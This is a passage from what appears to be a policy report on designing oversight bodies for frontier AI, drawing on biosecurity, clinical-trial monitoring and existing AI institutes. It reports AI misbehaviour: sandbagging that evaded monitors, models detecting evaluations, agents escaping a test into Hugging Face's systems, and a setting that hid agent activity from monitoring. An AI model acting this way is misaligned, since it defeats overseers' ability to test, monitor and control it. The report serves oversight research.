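| To publish without clearance | No legal right, but it did publish in 2012 | The public could read the majority's reasons and the dissenters' |
| To warn a second authority | None | Osterholm's complaint became public through a leak |

The board's 2022 statute, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* in the U.S. Code, lets it advise federal departments but gives it none of these four powers.

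An oversight body's legal right to documents matters most when its relations with the developer have broken down. The Office of Technology Assessment seems never to have used its subpoena power, but its staff could ask powerful members of Congress for help. A body without such allies needs its own right to documents, with a penalty for developers that refuse. Developers can fairly object that each additional reader could leak the material. The answer is to limit who sees it and where, for example by having evaluators work on a company's premises, and to punish leaks.

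An oversight body that waits for requests before starting an inquiry will seldom study anything that embarrasses the people making the requests. But members who choose their own subjects may spend a small staff's time on personal favourites. A founder could therefore reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for inquiries that a majority of members choose.

Publishing was the board's strongest point in practice. Its members explained their first recommendation in *Science* in January 2012, and the board's findings of March 30 gave the dissenters' arguments in some detail. The National Academies' *Official Statements*, a list of documents from the dispute, includes both. But the board depended on officials' goodwill. A charter could give the government 30 days to remove specific dangerous details, and let the body publish if the government doesn't respond in that time. It should not let the government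 change the body's conclusions.

The board's recommendations went to the NIH director and the health secretary, who decided what to do with them. Officials from eight parts of the government, all in the executive branch, sit on the board without a vote. A sister committee, the National Biodefense Science Board, can also report to committees of Congress, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*. Greg Koblentz, a biodefence expert, told Reuters that an advisory body should ideally not report to the organisation it oversees. If it has to, a good second best is the right to inform a legislative committee when an agency has ignored a written warning for, say, 60 days.

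The new review body is stronger than the old board in some of these respects. It can ask for more information about a proposal, and researchers who make false declarations can lose federal money for up to five years. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk, but even at that maximum, about three in four false declarations would escape the audit in a given year. It must report publicly once a year, but the policy gives it no route to Congress. Although the policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, the agencies that fund the research set it up. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead create an independent board with the power to approve or refuse funding.

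### Tiered disclosure

A body can release different amounts of detail to different readers instead of publishing everything or nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose this for a US body that tests frontier AI. The public would see ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence to help the testers design better tests, but the government would not write the tests.

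Suppose the body tests a new model in May and discovers that it can break into control software used by many water companies, through a flaw nobody knew about. With the developer's safeguards switched on, the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. The body divides the finding like this:

| Tier | Reader | In May | By September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Everyone | Cyber risk "high"; version and test date; a note that the body is withholding one detail | Rating lowered after a new test; the May rating stays on record |
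| Confidential findings | The developer | Success in 6 of 20 attempts; the kinds of request that got past the safeguards | No successes in 20 attempts after the developer's changes |
| Classified detail | The national cybersecurity agency and the legislature's intelligence committee | The flaw and how the model used it | Released once the water companies have installed a repair |

The agency warns the software's maker in May, so the secrecy gives the water companies time to protect themselves. The developer can correct factual errors in the public rating but cannot block it. The public also needs to know how many attempts the testers made. If the model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the new rating should not be "safe".

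The biosecurity board's advice of December 2011 was an early attempt at the same thing, but it failed largely because the middle tier did not exist and nobody could create it during a crisis. Confidential sharing should be easier for AI in one way, because often only the developer can repair a model's safeguards, whereas health officials in many countries might have needed the bird flu details. This advantage disappears once a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

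A non-disclosure agreement that covers outside testers' results can suppress the public rating as effectively as classification. The founding document should therefore state that no agreement with a developer can cover the rating.

### How secrecy spreads, and what might limit it

The main objection to this system is that the secret tiers will gradually come to include material that should be public. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but are rarely punished for withholding something harmless. Companies have commercial reasons to call bad results confidential, and agencies can use the same label to hide their mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security designations "expand when left undefined", so they want the tiers in place from the first day.

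The health department's handling of risky pathogen research supports the objection. GAO found that the department tells other federal officials how many projects involve the more dangerous pathogens and what precautions apply, but does not report this more widely. Some of the department's own officials favoured sharing general information about the reviews. In 2023 GAO had also recommended that the department publish more about who reviews these proposals, including their expertise, but by December 2025 the department had not done so. A count of projects or a description of the reviewers' qualifications would probably not help a terrorist.

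The new policy may do little to improve this. Trump's order had called for a public source of information about risky projects, including those the government had stopped. The policy requires an annual report on the new body's recommendations, but exempts anything that might compromise national security, laboratory safety, business secrets, personal information or intellectual property. These exemptions are broad enough that a cautious official could withhold most of a report.

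People who favour secrecy have a very strong argument that a government can publish a withheld detail later but can never take back a published one. This justifies withholding the detail at first, but not for ever, and not withholding the conclusion with it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment published its unwelcome conclusion about missile defence even though the full study was classified.

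Some limits on secrecy already exist. The health secretary must name the legal exemption that applies before the biosecurity board can close a meeting, and an annual report must list the closed meetings and summarise the board's recommendations. These rules are useful, but the department that may want the secrecy also decides whether to allow it.

A founder could make every decision to withhold material expire after a set period, perhaps one year, when the body would have to publish the material or give new reasons for withholding it. The public report could state how many findings the body was withholding in each tier, so that readers could see a sudden rise. Someone outside both the developer and the agency, such as a judge with a security clearance, could settle disputes about a finding's tier. These rules would take staff time and would sometimes lead to a mistaken release. They also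 apply only to written findings, and would not help if a body stopped producing public reports, as the US centre for testing AI models did in 2026. The founding law should therefore require a public report on every completed test by a fixed date, even if the report can contain only the rating.

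## Timing the work across the life of a technology

The Office of Technology Assessment usually took 18 to 24 months to complete a study, and even its supporters complained that it was slow. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it doubles five times during an 18-month assessment (18 ÷ 3.6 = 5), growing by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when the study began, the best model at publication could complete a 32-hour task, about four days' work for a person.

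Shorter intervals leave much smaller gaps.

| Time between the test and the report | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.7 | 102 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 3 weeks | 0.2 | 1.1 times |

### What the doubling time covers

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models are usually much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can score them. The people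 METR timed started each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours.

Horizons in other fields can be very different. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Estimates for single models are also imprecise. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

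The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% either way would mean that the time horizon grows by a factor of between about 23 and 47 over 18 months. Even at seven months per doubling, the slow end of METR's earlier long-run estimate, it would grow by a factor of about six.

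A 32-fold increase in task length does not mean a 32-fold increase in difficulty, let alone in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models also lag on work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

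The strongest challenge to this calculation comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, so if real work followed the same trend with a lag, the problem would only be delayed. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continues, a slow assessment will go out of date more gradually than the calculation suggests.

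The calculation applies only to findings about what models can do. A study of who should pay for the damage an AI model causes may still be sound after 18 months. A standing body can spend longer on such questions if it reports on capabilities separately and much more often.

### How a data monitoring committee works

Nobody knows all of a drug's effects before patients take it, so review continues during trials and after approval. Ethics committees and regulators check the plan before a trial, and regulators collect reports of side effects after approval. In between, many trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of experts who review the results as they accumulate. The RAC did not see the results of Jesse Gelsinger's trial as they came in.

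Writing an oversight committee's rules before a trial has results prevents anyone from choosing a stopping rule because it suits the results. Researchers did this for CAIRO6, a trial of drug treatment around surgery for bowel cancer that has spread inside the abdomen. The rules are in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, though many trials put them in a separate charter. The committee consists of a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, researchers should describe their committee or explain why they do not need one.

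The committee can then see results that the sponsor cannot. In *The coArtHA trial*, which compares treatments for high blood pressure in Lesotho and Tanzania, only the committee can see the results by treatment group. A sponsor who saw an early lead might want to stop the trial too soon, and doctors who saw it might steer their patients away from the treatment that was behind.

The monitoring committee reviews the trial at set points, which in CAIRO6 come after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment. The trial ends at the first review if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group. After each review, the committee advises the trial's steering committee on whether to continue. The steering committee decides, but it sends the advice to the ethics committee and identifies any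 part it is not following.

The arrangement has weaknesses. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* points out that the sponsor convenes the committee, so the sponsor can pick easygoing members. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, under a rule cited in Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). But Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) reports that sponsors are using committees more and more.

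### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

If a treatment has no effect, a researcher who tests the results once, at the usual 5% level, has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If a committee tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result that reaches the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. That is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) expected from five separate sets of patients, because each test includes the patients from the earlier ones and the results therefore tend to agree.

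The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. *Effect of high-dose intravenous vitamin C on organ support-free days* used the O'Brien–Fleming method for its trial, which is very strict early on, when there are few data, and relaxes later. The last column of the table gives the method's thresholds for five looks, which together produce a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, testing at 5% each time | Level required by O'Brien–Fleming |
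|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.1% |

A simpler solution is to apply the same very strict standard at every check of the data. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* requires a difference of about three standard errors, which chance alone produces in roughly 0.3% of tests. Five checks would then raise a false alarm less than 1.4% of the time, so the trial needs no fixed schedule for them.

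Strict thresholds also delay the response to real harm. The CAIRO6 rule on complications avoids this delay because it sets a limit on the gap between the groups and requires no significance test. This raises the risk of stopping the trial unnecessarily but protects patients sooner, and an AI oversight body might reasonably accept the same trade-off for the most serious dangers.

Repeated testing can also make a dangerous AI model look safe. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and the developer runs five separate tests, the model has a 23% chance of passing at least once. Evaluators therefore need a record of every attempt, including the ones the developer abandoned.

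### Where the comparison with AI fails

A clinical trial has a fixed endpoint, such as survival after three years, but a general-purpose model has none because people keep finding new uses for it. Evaluators also lack a control group. They can compare a model with its predecessor or with skilled people, but they cannot observe the same company or country without the model.

Unlike a drug, which stays the same throughout a trial, an AI model may be changed by its developer every week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to a model's setup, such as different standing instructions, that make an old test result misleading.

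Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that while OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. It also reports that OpenAI's Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests in ways that monitors built to catch this missed. Bad behaviour can also increase during training and then disappear from view before the final version, so a check just before release may come too late to find it.

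The greatest difference is that a monitoring committee sees results the sponsor does not, while an AI developer sees all the results first and decides what to show. The nearest equivalent to the committee's private access is a set of test questions that the developer never sees. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such questions without the auditor's consent. They also recommend that auditors register their measures and pass marks before testing, which would serve the same purpose as a trial's charter.

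### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the whole company instead of a single model. An audit can correctly find that a public product behaves well and still miss a riskier internal version with wider permissions. They define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much to trust a favourable finding.

| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
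|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
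| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions; records of computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

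They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Their cost estimates are loose guesses, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might carry out such audits. Even so, the framework is useful because it specifies what an auditor will probably miss. For example, a founder cannot rely on three weeks of testing to rule out hidden training runs.

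The levels describe how deeply auditors look. They should examine things that change quickly more often than things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings.

Each finding would also name the model version, safeguards and form of release it applies to, and would lapse or be downgraded after an important change. There is no agreement yet on which changes count as important. A founder could begin with a short list, such as retraining, access to a new tool or the removal of a safeguard, and add other changes when they turn out to matter.

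### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, have a similar concern but focus on what developers do with models internally. They want independent evaluators to work in a developer's offices, with about the same access as its own risk staff. Nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses already have resident inspectors.

The first trial of the idea took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The employee found that changing a single setting could hide most of an agent's activity from monitoring. METR said this would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of the company's systems. Another bug meant that agents weren't monitored if other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed that bug within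 a day.

A second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how this had happened. They planned two days on site and needed six. They could not question the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing.

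Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least three things: whether monitoring catches harmful actions by internal agents, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use. They want the following arrangements:

- Evaluators are present continuously, and a serious incident or major change triggers a closer investigation.
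- They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer may remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators say whether the removals affect their conclusions.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and the company publishes which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

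If the board also fails to act, the evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement would specify in advance which body receives the report, how serious a concern must be, and what information the evaluators must still leave out. Charnock and colleagues list this step among the extensions to their starting point because companies might refuse to join a voluntary scheme that includes it. They also want individual evaluators to keep their whistleblower rights.

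This is the weakest part of the proposal as a basis for public oversight. Until the extension is in place, the evaluators' only formal route for a serious concern ends with the company's own board. CAIRO6 suggests a simpler rule, under which the evaluators could notify a public body whenever the company declines a safety recommendation, with the company's reasons attached. Nobody would have to argue about whether a concern is serious enough to report, and the body could ignore minor cases.

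Company leaders have made promises that partly meet the proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access. A company can withdraw such promises, so a founder should put the access into law where possible.

### A schedule for the life of a model

A founder could combine the two proposals with the practice of clinical trials in a schedule like this one.

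| Stage | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who looks | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A run above an agreed size starts, then at set points during it | Saved intermediate versions; a random sample of training tasks; the developer's own tests | Evaluators inside the company | Correction of the training tasks; a recommendation to pause |
| Internal use | Before staff first use the model, then continuously | Agents' logs and permissions; share of activity monitored; attempts to get past the restrictions | Evaluators inside the company | Tighter permissions; removal from sensitive systems; a report to the board |
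| Release | The developer proposes a date | Tests with safeguards on and off; proof that the tested version is the one for release | The public testing body and outside auditors | Release, release with conditions, or delay |
| Major update | Retraining, a new tool, a weaker safeguard or a jump in ability | Repeats of every test the change could affect | Outside auditors, alerted by automatic monitoring | The old finding lapses; the auditors issue a new one |
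| Incident | Serious harm, an escape or a failed safeguard | Complete logs; the exact model involved; interviews | Evaluators inside the company and a second organisation | Restriction or suspension; notice to the government; a public account |
| Withdrawal | The developer retires the model, or nobody can correct a dangerous fault | A list of remaining copies and users; proof that access has ended | The public testing body | A final report; warnings to anyone who still has a copy |

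Training and internal use need attention first, because the pre-release check in current American proposals does not cover them. When a developer withdraws a model, it should keep a secure copy of the model and its logs for several years, because investigators may need to query the model later.

Two state laws already set intervals for reporting and auditing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they follow another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of whether a developer complies with the law. By METR's figures, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 10 in a year. At that rate, an annual audit is too slow to track what a developer's models can do, though it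 is suitable for checking the developer's procedures.

Many of the triggers are visible only inside the company, so a developer could fail to report an update or describe a major one as minor. Automatic records of changes, surprise visits and a penalty for failing to notify would help. The schedule should also shrink when a check stops finding anything, as the case-by-case review of gene therapy eventually did, provided that incident reporting continues.

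### Cost, security and closeness to the host

For the largest developers, a shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A level 1 audit would cost roughly what the Office of Technology Assessment spent on a typical study, before adjusting for inflation. But each evaluator who moves into one company is unavailable to test models elsewhere. The three-week pilot at Anthropic occupied one person and covered only part of the company's monitoring. A new scheme should therefore start with the few most advanced developers and with internal use. Smaller companies could make do with periodic audits until there are more evaluators.

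Companies also worry about security, because evaluators in the building may overhear plans unrelated to safety or later take what they have learned to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues answer that remote testing is also risky, because the company has to open sensitive systems to outsiders over the internet. On site, the company can issue evaluators its own laptops, escort them, log what they do and forbid them to take copies away. It can also require a waiting period before they join a rival.

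These controls protect the company better than they serve the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers must trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. A public body with access to the full report could check that judgment without revealing the evidence to competitors.

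The objection about closeness is harder to answer. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hope for a job, and may soften a finding to be invited back. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, imposing a waiting period before they can work for the company, and having colleagues outside the building review their findings. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to fund audits from level 3 upwards.

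Rotating embedded evaluators loses some of the familiarity that makes them useful. An evaluator who had arrived only a week earlier would probably not have found the setting that let agents escape monitoring at Anthropic. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

A founder could also split the resident evaluator's job in two. Resident evaluators would gather the evidence, and a small committee whose members never work at the company would decide whether to recommend a pause, much as a monitoring committee does for a clinical trial. The committee members would have fewer friendships with company staff to protect. But they would depend on the resident evaluators for nearly everything they knew, so they would need the right to visit the company and question its staff directly.

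## How existing AI bodies fare on these choices

Governments now have four main expert bodies for frontier AI. The American and British ones employ staff who test models, while the European Union and the United Nations have panels of outside experts. The two testing bodies were set up in November 2023, and the members of both panels took up their posts in 2026. None has existed long enough to prove durable, but the American one has been through enough trouble that parts of its design can be judged.

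### The US centre for testing AI models

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name in 2025. In 2026 it renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

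The centre has no founding statute and gets $10 million a year, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That budget would cover the computing for about 25 investigations like the one by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, with nothing left for staff.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

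Nothing in the current design protects the centre's director. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the acting director.

The centre's client is also unclear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was also reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under them. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.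 All these sources were anonymous, and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they all describe more White House involvement in running the centre.

The move could help the centre. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making AI policy. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment partly supports this view, because that office closed when the few people who controlled its budget had no use for it. A developer may also hand over a model sooner if the president's staff ask for it.

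Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The president's science council mainly advises the president, but test results are also useful to Congress, allied governments and businesses that build on the models. All of them need to know whether the testers wrote the conclusions themselves. Informal reporting makes this harder to establish than a formal transfer would, because no document states who may change a finding. It also ties the centre to one president, and the next may treat it as presidents have treated their predecessors' bioethics councils.

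The centre takes part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but it has no legal power to stop a release. In September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

The Commerce Department itself can act much more forcefully. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and it reversed the order after 18 days. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the department acted at its own discretion, without a statutory process. The department can therefore have a model disabled without a published test, and the centre that tests models has no such power. Requiring the department to publish a test result with each order to disable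 a model would make its decisions easier to defend and give the centre more influence.

The public currently sees none of the centre's test results. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data. Some details may be too dangerous to publish, and a centre without a permanent head may struggle to approve anything, but it could still release a simple rating. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so industry opposition does not explain the centre's weakness very well.

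### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the US centre's, although most of the companies it wants to test are American. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its work away from subjects such as bias and towards crime and national security.

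Ministers set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, so they could close it without one. Like the British and German technology assessment offices, it sits inside a large host organisation, but its host, a government department, also has the job of attracting AI companies to Britain. The government's 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered data centres and the use of AI in public services as well as security research. The institute may feel some pressure to soften its criticism of models from companies its department is trying to attract, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

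The institute relies on agreements with companies because it has no legal right to test their models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models. The following spring, the press reported that most had not given the institute a model before release. Access then improved, and in late 2024 the British and American testers jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

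Companies probably cooperate because the testers find flaws that they can then fix. Governments also hold secret knowledge, for example about biological weapons, that developers need for realistic tests and cannot get elsewhere. These incentives are stronger than goodwill but weaker than the threat of losing an NIH grant. A company in a hurry can still refuse testing, and it might refuse for the model that most needs it. The agreements also mainly cover models around the time of release, so they leave out much of what developers do with models internally.

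Full-time staff carry out the institute's tests, and some of the first senior recruits came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung at OpenAI. Such recruits know how developers train and test models, which part-time advisers often do not. The institute should still publish their past ties and any shares they hold, and require a waiting period before they join a company whose models they have tested.

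The institute's best feature is its publishing record. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested, which was unwelcome to the developers. It continued to publish results for named models in 2026, after the US centre had stopped. A harder test would be a finding unwelcome to its own government, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service. The institute has no statutory right to publish such a finding if ministers object.

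### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's panel has the firmest legal basis of the four because the AI Act requires it. The European Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026 for two-year terms. They advise national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists systemic risks, evaluation methods and model classification among their subjects.

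The panel can also act on its own initiative. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and their reasons. The Commission can then request documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or remove it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

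None of the other three bodies can start a legal process like this. But the Commission decides whether to act on an alert, and the Act itself sets no deadline for that decision. The panel also cannot demand information from a developer and has to ask the Commission to request it. The Commission could easily ignore an alert that nobody outside knew about, so the panel should at least announce the date of each alert and the model it concerns.

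So far the panel's traceable influence has been on the questions the Commission asks companies. The members held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They then contributed to requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

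The panel met in person for the first time on November 23. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions, and the members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account mentions no alert. So five months after their appointment, the members were still planning most of their work.

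The AI Office may also be too small to follow up on what the panel suggests. On August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October, critics within Europe were faulting the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing a developer has used.

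The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish declarations of interests, which is stricter than the Commission's rules for the outside evaluators it appoints. The Act's requirements mainly address ties to industry. However, the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November letter. Declarations should therefore cover advocacy as well as company money, though his role is no reason to exclude him.

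The two-year terms offer little protection because the Commission appointed all the experts at once and could replace the whole panel in 2028 without dismissing anyone. Appointing half of the next panel for three years would stagger the terms.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest client of the four bodies, since it reports to all 193 members of the United Nations. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered 40 unpaid posts with three-year terms. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

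The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and that the United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. So many people were involved in the selection that no single government could easily pack the panel. But the Assembly, with its 193 members, may be as hard for the panel to rely on as Congress was for the Office of Technology Assessment, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is already hostile.

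The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence writes annual reports on civilian uses of AI and shorter briefs on new developments. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes this task as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Office of Technology Assessment, which also served a client whose members disagreed, avoided recommendations too.

The preliminary report came out on July 1, 2026. According to Le Poidevin's summary for Reuters, its main message was that AI is developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, so nobody can guarantee that it will not cause catastrophic harm. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for relying heavily on data from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments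 of their own systems. They also criticised it for noting that "no member endorses every point" without showing where the members disagreed. The US biosecurity board was more open about its split vote on bird flu in 2012.

The panel has no right to demand information, so it depends on what others publish or choose to share. It can still work quickly, and on September 21 it released a brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that a real system had now combined the three conditions under which researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI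 agents. It was also concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete an assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that the UN's AI panel gave up much of this process for speed and independence, and that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The UN says the panel's findings do not need its approval. An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have given readers a record of objections without letting anyone change the scientists' text.

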